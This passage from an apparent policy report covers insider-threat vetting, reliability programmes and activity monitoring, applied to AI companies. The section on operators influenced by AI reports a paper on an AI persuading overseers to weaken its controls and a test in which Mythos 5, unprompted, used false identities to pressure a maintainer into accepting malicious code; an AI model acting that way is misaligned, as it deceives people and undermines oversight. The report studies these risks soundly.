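The number of pending investigations had been falling for over a year, but rose by 20,000 in the latest quarter. DCSA had hoped to reach about 80,000 cases by the end of September. The Council attributes the rise to higher demand, including follow-up on continuous vetting alerts, but does not say how much came from alerts. The rise is a practical problem because the main selling point of continuous vetting is speed, and an alert that arrives within a day loses part of that advantage if it then waits three months for an investigator. More frequent checking moves some of the work from scheduled reviews to investigations of flagged people, as the arithmetic of false alarms would suggest.

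### What an alert count leaves out

The Council separates alerts on national security staff that gave the government new information from those that repeated what the employee or someone else had already reported. This matters because an alert about an arrest saves no time if the employee reported it the next morning. The Council says that alerts continue to provide actionable information that was not previously known. But neither of its two publications states how much sooner alerts reveal these facts than a reinvestigation would have, or how many alerts end in revocation.

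Continuous vetting should identify an unreported arrest sooner than periodic reinvestigation did, by an average of about five years at Secret level and two and a half at Top Secret. These rough estimates are half the old reinvestigation intervals, before subtracting the time taken to check the alert. The improvement is large, but it applies only to conduct that enters the databases.

Revocation figures would help, but they wouldn't show how much harm was prevented, because most people who lose a clearance over debts were probably never going to sell secrets. As a better test, the government could count how many employees later found to have spied, leaked or stolen had set off an alert beforehand, and compare this with the number of alerts it had to investigate. It would also need an estimate, which nobody has, of how many insiders remain undetected.

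In a 2024 GAO survey of 45 agencies that employ about 80% of federal staff, at least 31 said that enrolment in the automated checks had reduced risk, saved money or brought some other benefit. The reform had improved agencies' ability to manage risk while taking on new staff, according to 51% of them, while 27% saw no change and 9% thought their ability had become worse. Fewer contractors, an estimated 22%, reported an improvement, and 45% reported no change. Among contractors, 35% had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed an alert.

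These are opinions about a reform that was only partly in place, and the question about risk concerned hiring rather than people already in their jobs. Agencies can judge well whether information reaches them sooner, but they are much less able to judge whether it has prevented a betrayal, because a prevented betrayal and an undetected one look the same to them.

### When American spies turned

Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a study for the US Defense Department, is the standard collection of American espionage cases. It is based on published sources and covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, grouped by when their offences began.

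Several of the most damaging spies of that period began spying years after the government had cleared them, so even perfect initial vetting would not have stopped them. John Walker was an experienced Navy communications officer when he walked into the Soviet embassy in the late 1960s. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and started selling secrets in 1985. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and approached Soviet intelligence three years later. Ana Montes is the best-known exception, because Cuban intelligence had recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985.

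Ames, Hanssen and Montes each spied for nine years or more, so each should have been due for at least one five-yearly review during that time. Whether automated record checks would have done better depends on the spy. Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a civil servant's salary and made large cash deposits that banks had to report, the kind of evidence continuous vetting is designed to find. Montes acted out of conviction, took almost no money and lived modestly, so she would have passed credit checks however often they were run.

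Famous cases are not a random sample, and even the full collection leaves out spies who hadn't been caught by 2015, probably including many who left no records. It also includes people who broke export-control or trade-secret laws, some of whom may never have needed a clearance. The collection supports Martin and Mercer's claim that insiders often turn after joining, but shares calculated from it are not reliable estimates for all spies.

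### Jack Teixeira and the warnings in his unit

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and held a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with members of online chat groups. He had no foreign handler and seems to have wanted mainly to impress his friends. In November 2024, a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

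He kept his access even though people in his unit repeatedly noticed that something was wrong. In September 2022 a colleague saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put the paper in his pocket. In October, after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence that his job did not require. At the end of January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his work.

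The Air Force Inspector General investigated the leak and concluded that some members of the unit knew enough to alert security officials but deliberately did not report everything they knew, partly because they feared an overreaction. The Inspector General thought a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months.

The Defense Department had announced in October 2021 that its entire cleared workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting, so the automated checks were presumably running on Teixeira the whole time. Those checks look for events such as arrests, debts and foreign travel. They had little to detect in his case, because reading intelligence outside his duties produced no such record and the memos about it stayed within his unit. Earlier, his high school had suspended him over remarks about weapons, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit because of the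 suspension. Both events happened before he received his clearance, so they raise doubts about the decision to grant it rather than about the checks that followed.

Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. Many curious young airmen must have read things they had no need to read, and most never leaked anything. Even so, the useful information was what his colleagues knew and his supervisors had on file, and searching more outside databases would not have found it. An organisation could have helped much more by making it easy to report a worry about a colleague without immediately ending that colleague's career. Some employers of people who handle dangerous systems go further and run a formal programme that combines reports from colleagues with health and fitness checks.

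### Government help for AI companies

The government runs this system for its own staff and contractors, so employees of AI companies mostly fall outside it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, better physical security for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting", which could give the companies partial access to the government's system.

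The offer is voluntary, and the memorandum does not specify which employees the government would help to vet, which records it would search, or whether it would check people once or enrol them for continuous checks. The deadline passed on 3 October, ten days before the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

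Federal help could solve a legal problem for companies in California. If an employer there buys an investigative report on a worker from an outside firm, state law requires it to tell the worker the nature of the inquiry, get written consent and offer a copy. Khawam and Schnabel report that a counter-espionage specialist told the Senate these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. They suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

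This would protect the government's sources, but the company would be acting on advice it could not examine, and the employee would have few specifics to respond to. Federal contractors already have a similar complaint when they cannot find out what prompted an alert. If the government makes such recommendations, it should at least offer an appeal to someone who can read the full file, because a researcher who loses access to the models may in effect lose the job.

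AI companies have meanwhile been building their own counterintelligence teams. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. According to the Straits Times' *Help wanted*, most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, and OpenAI has advertised for an investigator with counterintelligence skills. These hires show that the companies take espionage seriously, but not whether they recheck their existing staff.

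Jay Clayton could connect the government's vetting system with the AI companies. As Director of National Intelligence, he sets vetting policy for people with access to the most sensitive information, and he also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that he called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" after the Force's first meeting in October 2026. The Force set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. The listed subjects did not include staff vetting.

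### The letter that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff

A week after the offer of help, the Commerce Department took a much blunter approach. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for all of them.

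No one has said that any employee did anything wrong. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company had examined a demonstration and considered the results minor and easy to reproduce with other public models. The order still had the effect of a mass suspension. Foreign staff lost access because of their citizenship and a flaw in the product.

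Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June after two weeks of talks. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce's letter also ended the licence requirement for "deemed exports" (releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States). The withdrawal applied only to these models, and Khawam and Schnabel warn that the government could still send a letter imposing similar controls on another model. They also cite a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

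### Vetting by nationality

Supporters of nationality rules can point to ordinary export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California as an export to the engineer's home country. A foreign government may be able to threaten an employee's parents or refuse to renew a passport, and it has less leverage over someone with no ties to that country. Mint's *AI national security threat* quotes Amy Kremer of Humans First, a US advocacy group, who thinks AI companies face too few federal safeguards and that even knowing who their partners are could help an adversary. The article mentions Alfozan, who is a Saudi citizen, and also a former Google engineer who was convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

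Two cases are not enough to show that foreign staff are more dangerous than American staff. That would require knowing what share of each group steals or spies, and nobody has published either figure. If one in a thousand American employees were a threat, and the risk were five times higher among foreign staff, 99.5% of foreign staff would still be harmless.

A nationality rule could easily miss the people it is meant to catch. Alfozan was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and US export regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so an ordinary deemed-export rule would not have applied to him. Walker, Ames, Hanssen and Montes were all US citizens working in a system that reserves clearances for citizens almost without exception. The citizenship rule may have kept out other spies, but these cases show that an employer who has checked nationality still has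 to watch for people who change.

Excluding foreign researchers could do great harm. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them will since have become citizens or permanent residents, and some are Americans who studied abroad, so a ban would affect fewer people than the figure suggests. But it would also discourage researchers who have not yet moved, and China is recruiting actively. A gifted researcher who leaves for a competitor can legally take know-how there.

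Khawam and Schnabel would match the checks to each employee's access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run tests for biological or cyber dangers would face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest vetting, including continuous checks. Companies would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a stored file.

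This plan is better than a ban because it focuses on the damage a person could do. But the review of foreign contacts may make nationality a factor again. The export rules that Khawam and Schnabel draw on take into account regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. A Chinese engineer who phones her parents every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and so do most of her Chinese colleagues. Unless reviewers ask who the contacts are and what they want, the review will flag almost everyone from the same country. Automated record checks will not help much with someone who arrived two years ago, because she has only two years of American records.

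Limits on access avoid some of these difficulties because they apply to everyone, regardless of nationality. An engineer can't leak another project's files if he can't open them. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that after Alfozan's arrest, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access. OpenAI seems to have started tightening its controls before the arrest. In August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to an unnamed source in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026).

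Export law would still require nationality checks for some jobs. Khawam and Schnabel explain that Chinese nationals have no licence exception like those for partner countries, so a company must apply for a licence for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. Under the stricter arms-export rules, US policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, and companies may have to exclude them from certain weapons-related tests. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish clear rules for such cases so that companies don't have to guess the rules from a letter sent to one company.

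Congress may take up the question in 2027. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies, though that month's push for new export controls concerned chips rather than staff.

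## Reliability programmes for people who handle dangerous systems

Reliability programmes screen people who work with something dangerous for signs of instability, whereas security vetting mostly looks for disloyalty and dishonesty. The US government has run such programmes for nuclear work since the Cold War, and airline pilots go through similar medical checks. These programmes depend heavily on people reporting their own illnesses, which many have good reasons not to do.

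### The Energy Department's rules

The US Energy Department runs a reliability programme for staff and contractors who handle nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-grade material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* requires managers to consider, before adding a job to the programme, whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make adding it unnecessary. If so, managers must adopt those controls where practicable.

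A candidate for one of these jobs needs the department's "Q" clearance and then goes through four reviews. A supervisor assesses the candidate's conduct, a doctor and a psychologist assess the candidate's health, and a security specialist reads the candidate's personnel security file. A manager then weighs the findings on conduct and health together with drug and alcohol test results. Some candidates also take a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. An official certifies those who pass, and any doubt counts against the candidate. All four reviews recur at least every 12 months.

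The psychologist interviews each person every year and gives a written psychological test at entry and every third year. Random drug and alcohol tests take place at least once a year, and anyone called for one has two hours to appear. Managers can order further tests after an accident, or when two of them agree there is reasonable suspicion.

Between reviews, the programme relies on supervisors and colleagues to notice problems. Supervisors look for 13 kinds of concern, including repeated money problems, threats, unusual stress and marked changes in mood. Members must report worrying behaviour by certified colleagues, as well as any condition of their own that needs medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, members must see one of the programme's clinicians before resuming normal duties.

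A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately stop that person's sensitive work and bar them, even with an escort, from the areas where the material is kept. The supervisor must tell the programme's manager within 24 hours. Under the rules, temporary removal is a precaution rather than a finding of unfitness, and is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits.

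The manager then looks into the concern and can reinstate the person. If the manager decides against reinstatement, a more senior official can overrule that decision, keep the person off sensitive work until they complete treatment, or recommend revoking the certification. People who return after treatment for drug or alcohol problems face unannounced tests for three years.

The rules are much stricter after a revocation. The employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, but has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge will not consider evidence that the employee has recovered since the decision. An employee who reads the rules closely might therefore trust the promise that a removal is temporary less than intended.

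The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) gives the rules that form the programme's legal basis a five-year expiry date, which the department can extend. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless the department received significant objections.

### Weapons crews and power plants

The military's Personnel Reliability Program covers service members who work with nuclear weapons or help to control their use. A commander, advised by medical staff, decides who is fit for the work and can suspend someone at once without starting decertification. Military doctors treat most service members, so the programme can learn about a diagnosis without waiting for the patient to report it. This access also gives service members a reason to avoid military doctors or pay for private care.

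Nuclear power plants run lighter checks on far more people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* applies to anyone who can enter protected areas without an escort. It also applies to anyone who could affect the plant's safety or security electronically, including remotely. Everyone in the programme learns to recognise worrying behaviour, passes an exam on it, takes yearly refresher training and must report concerns. They must also report their own arrests and court cases, and an official has to reassess their access the same day.

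| | Energy Department | Military | Nuclear power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Department official | Commander | Plant's reviewing official |
| Health checks after entry | Medical and psychological review every year | Medical staff report relevant problems | Psychological reassessment every five years for critical jobs |
| Colleagues must report concerns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First response to a concern | Temporary removal | Suspension | Withdrawal of access during the inquiry |

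People in critical jobs at the plants include reactor operators, armed guards and computer network administrators. Someone who loses access for cause at one plant can't simply move to another, because the organisations that run the plants tell each other about these decisions. However, workers don't have to disclose some temporary withdrawals of access later if they were resolved in the worker's favour.

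Regulators now want to rely more on observation and less on scheduled checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would end repeat credit checks because experience has shown that they add little. Supervisors who see an employee often enough to form a sound opinion would no longer have to write a yearly review. Plants could also check criminal records less often if they signed up for arrest alerts from a service such as Rap Back.

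The same proposal would halve the random drug testing rate for most plant employees, from 50% a year to 25%, while keeping the higher rate for critical jobs. Plants would audit their access programmes every three years instead of every two. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the Commission is also retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorisation and fitness for duty, and moving their most important parts into broader ones. Daily observation may well be more useful than an annual form, but if supervisors start to overlook problems, fewer audits will make that harder to discover.

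### Decertification rates

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991), by the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams, reports Pentagon figures on decertification. In most years from 1975 to the mid-1980s, the military decertified about 3% to 5% of the roughly 100,000 people in its reliability programme, and drug abuse was a leading reason. The force was larger then and the rules were different, so these figures are a poor guide to today's rate.

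Even a current removal rate would not show how accurate the programme is. Suppose it removes 4,000 of 100,000 people. If 5,000 were unreliable and every removal was correct, the programme caught 80% of them. If 1,000 were unreliable and the programme caught half of them, 3,500 of the removals were mistakes. The rate is 4% in both cases. The rate may also rise because more people are ill, because managers have become stricter, or because members feel safer reporting.

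Drug tests are the easiest part of these programmes to check for accuracy. Nuclear plants send laboratories disguised samples whose contents they already know, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that these reveal unsatisfactory laboratory work every year, including failures to detect drugs. There is no equivalent test of whether a supervisor would notice that an employee is depressed. A regulator could ask independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of employees, including both those who were removed and those who were not, though clinicians make mistakes too.

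Test results also leave out anyone who cheats successfully. According to the Commission, 25% to 30% of drug-testing violations at nuclear facilities are detected attempts to defeat the test, usually with urine that isn't the donor's own. It wants to allow more saliva tests, because a collector can watch the person give the sample. People can also pass without cheating if the test doesn't cover the drug they use. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that airmen guarding nuclear missiles in Wyoming had used LSD, which the military had dropped from its standard drug tests years earlier.

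### The psychiatric history of Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had sent the letters and had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

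A federal judge later allowed a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists to study his sealed medical records. Their report, *The Amerithrax Case* (2011), found that Ivins already had a long history of mental disturbance when he joined the laboratory in 1980, and that this should have disqualified him from a clearance. He had told psychiatrists about violent thoughts, obsessions and break-ins. On an Army medical form in the 1980s, he put question marks beside symptoms that included hallucinations and improbable beliefs, but nobody followed up. He had also signed forms that would have let the Army obtain his records.

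The Army already had reasons to ask questions and permission to find the answers, so more frequent questionnaires would not have solved this. The Energy Department's yearly medical assessment would be better because one doctor has to combine all the findings, but it could fail in the same way if that doctor didn't ask for outside records.

The case is weaker evidence for screening than it first appears. No court tested the evidence against Ivins, and a 2011 National Academies review found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The panel that read his records already knew he had been accused of sending the letters. It did not examine the records of other scientists with troubled histories who never harmed anyone, so its report cannot show how many of them the same standard would exclude.

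The attacks led to proposals for reliability programmes in civilian laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a national programme. It found too little evidence that such measures reduce the threat from insiders to justify the burden on research.

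### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain. All 150 people on board died. The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report a year later.

Lubitz had a depressive episode during his training in 2008 and 2009. The aviation doctors who examined him each year knew about it, and his medical certificate stated that it would become invalid if he relapsed. He became ill again in December 2014 and saw several private doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Lubitz hid the illness from his employer, withheld several sick notes and kept flying.

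His last aviation medical was in July 2014. However thorough, a yearly examination had only about a 30% chance of falling within the three and a half months between his relapse and the crash. A sick-leave rule like the Energy Department's might have brought him to a company doctor sooner, but only if he had taken the leave openly. None of his private doctors warned the authorities, though they knew far more than any of the official examiners.

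The BEA thought Lubitz probably feared losing his right to fly, and it considered the financial consequences part of the problem. He had borrowed money for his training and had limited insurance against becoming unfit to work. German doctors also lacked clear guidance on when a danger to the public justified breaking a patient's confidence. The BEA recommended clearer rules on this, as well as peer support and better protection against loss of income.

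### Pilots who avoid the doctor

Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots for *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*. About 56% had avoided some form of healthcare because they were worried about losing their medical certificate. Around 46% had sought informal medical advice, and 27% had misrepresented or withheld information on a health questionnaire.

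These pilots chose to take part, and those angry about the system may have been more willing to answer. The survey also counted minor evasions together with serious ones, so it does not show that half of all pilots fly with a dangerous illness. Still, 27% admitted giving misleading medical information, which is a large share, and the true figure could be higher if some pilots distrusted the promise of anonymity. A severe penalty for reporting illness may therefore cause people to report less of it on official forms.

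Later work supports this. In 2023 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that pilots' reluctance to disclose mental health problems made it harder for the Federal Aviation Administration to reduce the risk. That October, an off-duty pilot named Joseph Emerson tried to shut down a plane's engines in flight while riding in the cockpit. He had taken psychedelic mushrooms two days earlier, and said he had avoided treatment for depression because he feared for his career. An expert committee advising the agency reported in 2024 that fear, stigma, cost and distrust discouraged pilots from getting help.

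Removing everyone who is mentally ill would not be sensible. *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (Wu et al., 2016) reported an anonymous survey in which nearly 13% of pilots met the threshold for depression and about 4% had recently had suicidal thoughts. Deliberate crashes are extremely rare, so nearly all of these pilots would never have harmed a passenger.

A stricter rule can leave more untreated people at work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 staff are depressed. If the employer permanently removes anyone who reports being depressed, perhaps only 20 will do so, and the other 80 will keep working untreated. If most people can expect to return, 80 might report it. The employer could remove 40 of them temporarily and let the other 40 work under a doctor's supervision, leaving only 20 untreated. Whether the second policy is safer depends on how well the doctors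 choose who may keep working.

### Peer support and the route back

Peer support gives a worried employee someone to talk to before the problem reaches a manager. In aviation, the first contact is usually a trained fellow pilot, who can suggest a doctor and keeps the conversation confidential unless there is a serious danger. European airlines have had to offer their pilots such a programme since 2021.

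The employee also needs to know what will happen next. Temporary removal on full pay protects the public while a doctor investigates, and it reduces the financial reason to hide an illness. Written conditions for return also help, because someone told to stay away until further notice may reasonably assume they have lost their job. The Energy Department's rules require written notice of a temporary removal within five business days, and its officials can require the employee to complete a particular treatment before reinstatement.

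Since the 1970s, American airlines have used a supervised programme to return pilots with alcohol problems to work. Its supporters say that it has brought back thousands of pilots and that relapse rates are low. A National Academies review in 2023 could not verify these claims because it could not obtain the data. Peer support is also hard to evaluate because, although employers can count how many people call, hardly anyone can show how many accidents the calls prevented.

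Support will not reach everyone. Lubitz might have refused it, especially if his illness had damaged his judgement, and some people will use confidentiality to gain time. A programme therefore still needs colleagues who will report danger and doctors who can override a patient's wishes in an emergency. The case for softer treatment is that it brings in many people who would otherwise hide their problems, so harsher measures can be kept for a small group.

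### What AI companies could borrow

No AI company appears to have announced a full reliability programme for its operators. The vetting proposed by Khawam and Schnabel would screen mainly for foreign influence, so a loyal person having a breakdown could pass every check. An AI company could add a small programme for the few people who can move model weights, switch off safeguards or grant wide permissions to agents.

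An AI company should first ask, as the Energy Department does, whether tighter controls would make a reliability programme unnecessary for a given job. If no engineer acting alone can export the model's weights, the company has much less need to know whether an engineer is depressed. Such controls are cheaper than medical screening and also protect the company from healthy people who want to steal.

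Yearly psychological tests and random drug tests would be poorly suited to AI companies. They make most sense for armed guards or reactor operators, whose impairment can cause disaster within minutes. Much harmful conduct at an AI company would need planning, and the person planning it could be sober. Private employers also face legal limits on health and emotion monitoring that do not apply in the same way to the armed forces.

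Voluntary reporting, temporary removal and a route back could work much better. A researcher who asks for a break should be able to give up sensitive permissions the same day and keep doing useful work. Pay protection would have to cover shares as well as salary, since AI researchers often receive much of their pay as shares that they earn over several years. Many will say they feel fine when they don't if a month away from the models would cost them a large block of shares.

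Behavioural observation is harder to judge. Good managers already notice when someone stops sleeping or becomes frightened of colleagues, but remote staff may go weeks without seeing anyone in person. Observers can also misread what they see. For example, an employee with dangerously low blood sugar may look drunk. The Energy Department's last category of concern covers any unusual conduct that suggests unreliability, and an AI company could easily misuse such a broad rule. Several AI researchers have resigned to warn the public, and a manager might treat such warnings as symptoms of unreliability. Decisions to remove someone should therefore rest on specific conduct. Only a doctor should receive medical details, and the employee should be able to appeal to someone outside their chain of command.

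### Operators influenced by an AI system

Operators of AI systems face a danger that reactor operators do not, because the system can talk to them. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) considers how an AI might persuade its overseers to weaken the controls on it. The decisions at risk include what to research, which permissions to grant, which alerts to take seriously and what safety policy to adopt.

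The argument rests on five imagined scenarios and a survey of eight experts. The typical respondent found most of the scenarios realistic, but the experts disagreed so much about which were the riskiest that nearly every scenario received every possible rank. Some thought an AI would struggle to get past monitoring, while others assumed it had and focused on how persuasive it would then be. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate how often this will happen.

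There is some evidence that the underlying behaviour is possible. Levy and colleagues cite research in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than human experts who were paid to do well. They also describe a test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Nobody had told the model to do this, and people spotted the attempt. But the maintainer was a stranger to the model, so the case does not show how an operator who works with it every day would respond.

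Attachment to an AI could also affect an operator's judgement, even if the AI doesn't try to manipulate anyone. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and published conversations with it. Google put him on paid leave and later dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. He did not steal the model, but someone with similar beliefs and wider access might feel obliged to protect a model from being changed or shut down.

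OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, a company of 5,000 people would have seven or eight such employees. The real number at an AI company could be quite different, since staff may be more sceptical than the public, or more exposed because they spend all day with the models.

A medical programme is poorly suited to this problem because an operator who has accepted a bad argument may be healthy, and believing that an AI system deserves moral consideration is not a sign of illness. Companies can instead protect the decision to loosen a model's restrictions. Before anyone does so, a second person who has not discussed the matter with that model should examine the evidence independently. Operators should also be able to say that they have become too close to a system and move to other work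 without a mark on their record.

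## Studies of monitoring employees' computer activity

Reliability programmes depend on people noticing a change in themselves or a colleague and then reporting it. Software that records computer activity does not rely on this, and it can cover thousands of employees at once. The most common approach, behaviour analytics, compares what each person does with what that person and similar colleagues usually do. Its value depends on how often unusual activity is harmful, which is hard to measure because few insiders do harm and companies seldom publish their records.

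### How behaviour analytics works

Maya, a hypothetical engineer at an AI company with 5,000 staff, is about to change jobs. The company's software logs when she signs in, which files she opens, whom she emails, which websites she visits and whether she plugs in a removable drive. It turns these logs into daily figures. Maya normally opens 20 to 60 internal documents a day, but for the past two weeks she has opened about 180 a day.

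The software compares the 180 files Maya opened in a day with two baselines. The count is higher than on any of her previous 90 days, so it scores 100 out of 100 against her own record. Her teammates rarely open more than 90, so it scores 98 against her peers. Companies need both baselines because some people always handle more files than their colleagues, and a whole team may get busier before a deadline. Maya's evening log-ins score 80, and her use of removable drives, which has not changed, scores 50. The average of the four scores is 82.

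The software then ranks all 5,000 employees. If the analysts have time to examine ten people a day and Maya ranks twelfth, nobody looks at her record. Two days later she ranks ninth, and an analyst opens her record and finds that she has been reading design documents from four projects, often at night.

An engineer may collect material to pass to a rival, to write handover notes for her successor, or to read up on the work of another team she is joining in the same company. The logs look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an analyst has to find out whether the engineer's manager asked for a handover, which job she is going to, and whether any files left the company. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) say that the context that explains odd behaviour often has to come from other sources,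 such as personnel records and project assignments.

Insiders can also make their behaviour look normal by changing it gradually, as Young, Memory and colleagues (2014) warn in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*. Someone who downloads 5% more each week will be downloading over two and a half times as much after 20 weeks, although each week looks much like the one before.

### The CERT datasets

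Most research on these detectors uses data from invented companies. The standard datasets come from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which built them with the firm ExactData for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They contain 500 days of simulated logs from a large organisation.

Glasser and Lindauer explain how they made the data in *Bridging the Gap* (2013). Each simulated employee has a personality, a circle of contacts, interests and a level of job satisfaction that can change. These traits affect the logs. For instance, if an employee's colleagues lose their jobs, his satisfaction falls and he starts arriving late. Counter-intelligence experts then helped write scripts for a few malicious insiders. In one script, a member of a team hit by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain. In another, which resembles Maya's case,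 an employee browses job sites, approaches competitors and steals data on a thumb drive.

The share of insiders varies greatly between versions:

| CERT version | Employees | Insiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 5% |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.125% |

Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, while fewer than a quarter used the more realistic version 6.2. According to the dataset's *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, version 4.2 contains an unrealistically high amount of malicious activity. If a detector caught 90% of malicious insiders and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, 87% of the people it flagged in version 4.2 would be malicious insiders, compared with only 10% in version 6.2, where such insiders make up a much smaller share of the people.

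Even individual actions are easier to study in these data than in a real company's records, because every action has a correct label, which no real company could provide. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version 4.2 contains almost 33 million actions, including 7,316 abnormal ones that experts inserted.

The project page *Dataset and Source Code* reports that existing detection methods have an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer dataset that the page presents. F1 combines the share of insiders caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The drop suggests that part of the near-perfect score came from peculiarities of CERT. ChimeraLog is also simulated, with language models playing the staff (*Chimera*, 2025), so 0.83 is not a forecast of performance in a real office.

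The results look worse when false alarms are counted. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that its detector reduced false alarms on part of version 4.2 of the CERT dataset from about 80 a day to six. Its most precise setting, which used only email data, was right on about 22.5% of the days it flagged. A simpler method raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but caught almost nobody. The paper wrongly calls CERT a real enterprise dataset, and so presents success in one simulation as evidence that the method works outside simulations.

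Results will probably be worse in practice. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detection system that Google built for its own staff, says that the harmless employees in CERT behave too predictably. Real employees do many more strange but innocent things, so a detector tuned on CERT may raise far more false alarms at work. CERT also has no chat threads, project tickets or descriptions of code changes, according to *OrgForge-IT* (2026). At an AI company, these contain much of the sensitive know-how.

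Glasser and Lindauer themselves thought researchers could use CERT to test whether software finds the 0.1% of employees who use removable drives most, but not whether those employees are more likely to be malicious. That link exists in the data only because somebody wrote it into the scripts. So if a detector catches the job-seeking thief, we learn that it can recognise the script, but almost nothing about whether Maya is stealing.

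Public data on real people exist but are a poor substitute. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses one such dataset, TWOS, which records 24 participants in a competition held to produce the data.

### Invented thieves among real employees

Senator and colleagues used a more realistic design. DARPA obtained the computer records of about 5,500 people at a company it could not name. Monitoring software on their machines recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. A separate team led by CERT then inserted invented malicious activity, modelled on known cases, into a few employees' records. The researchers learned whose records had been altered only after their detectors had ranked everyone.

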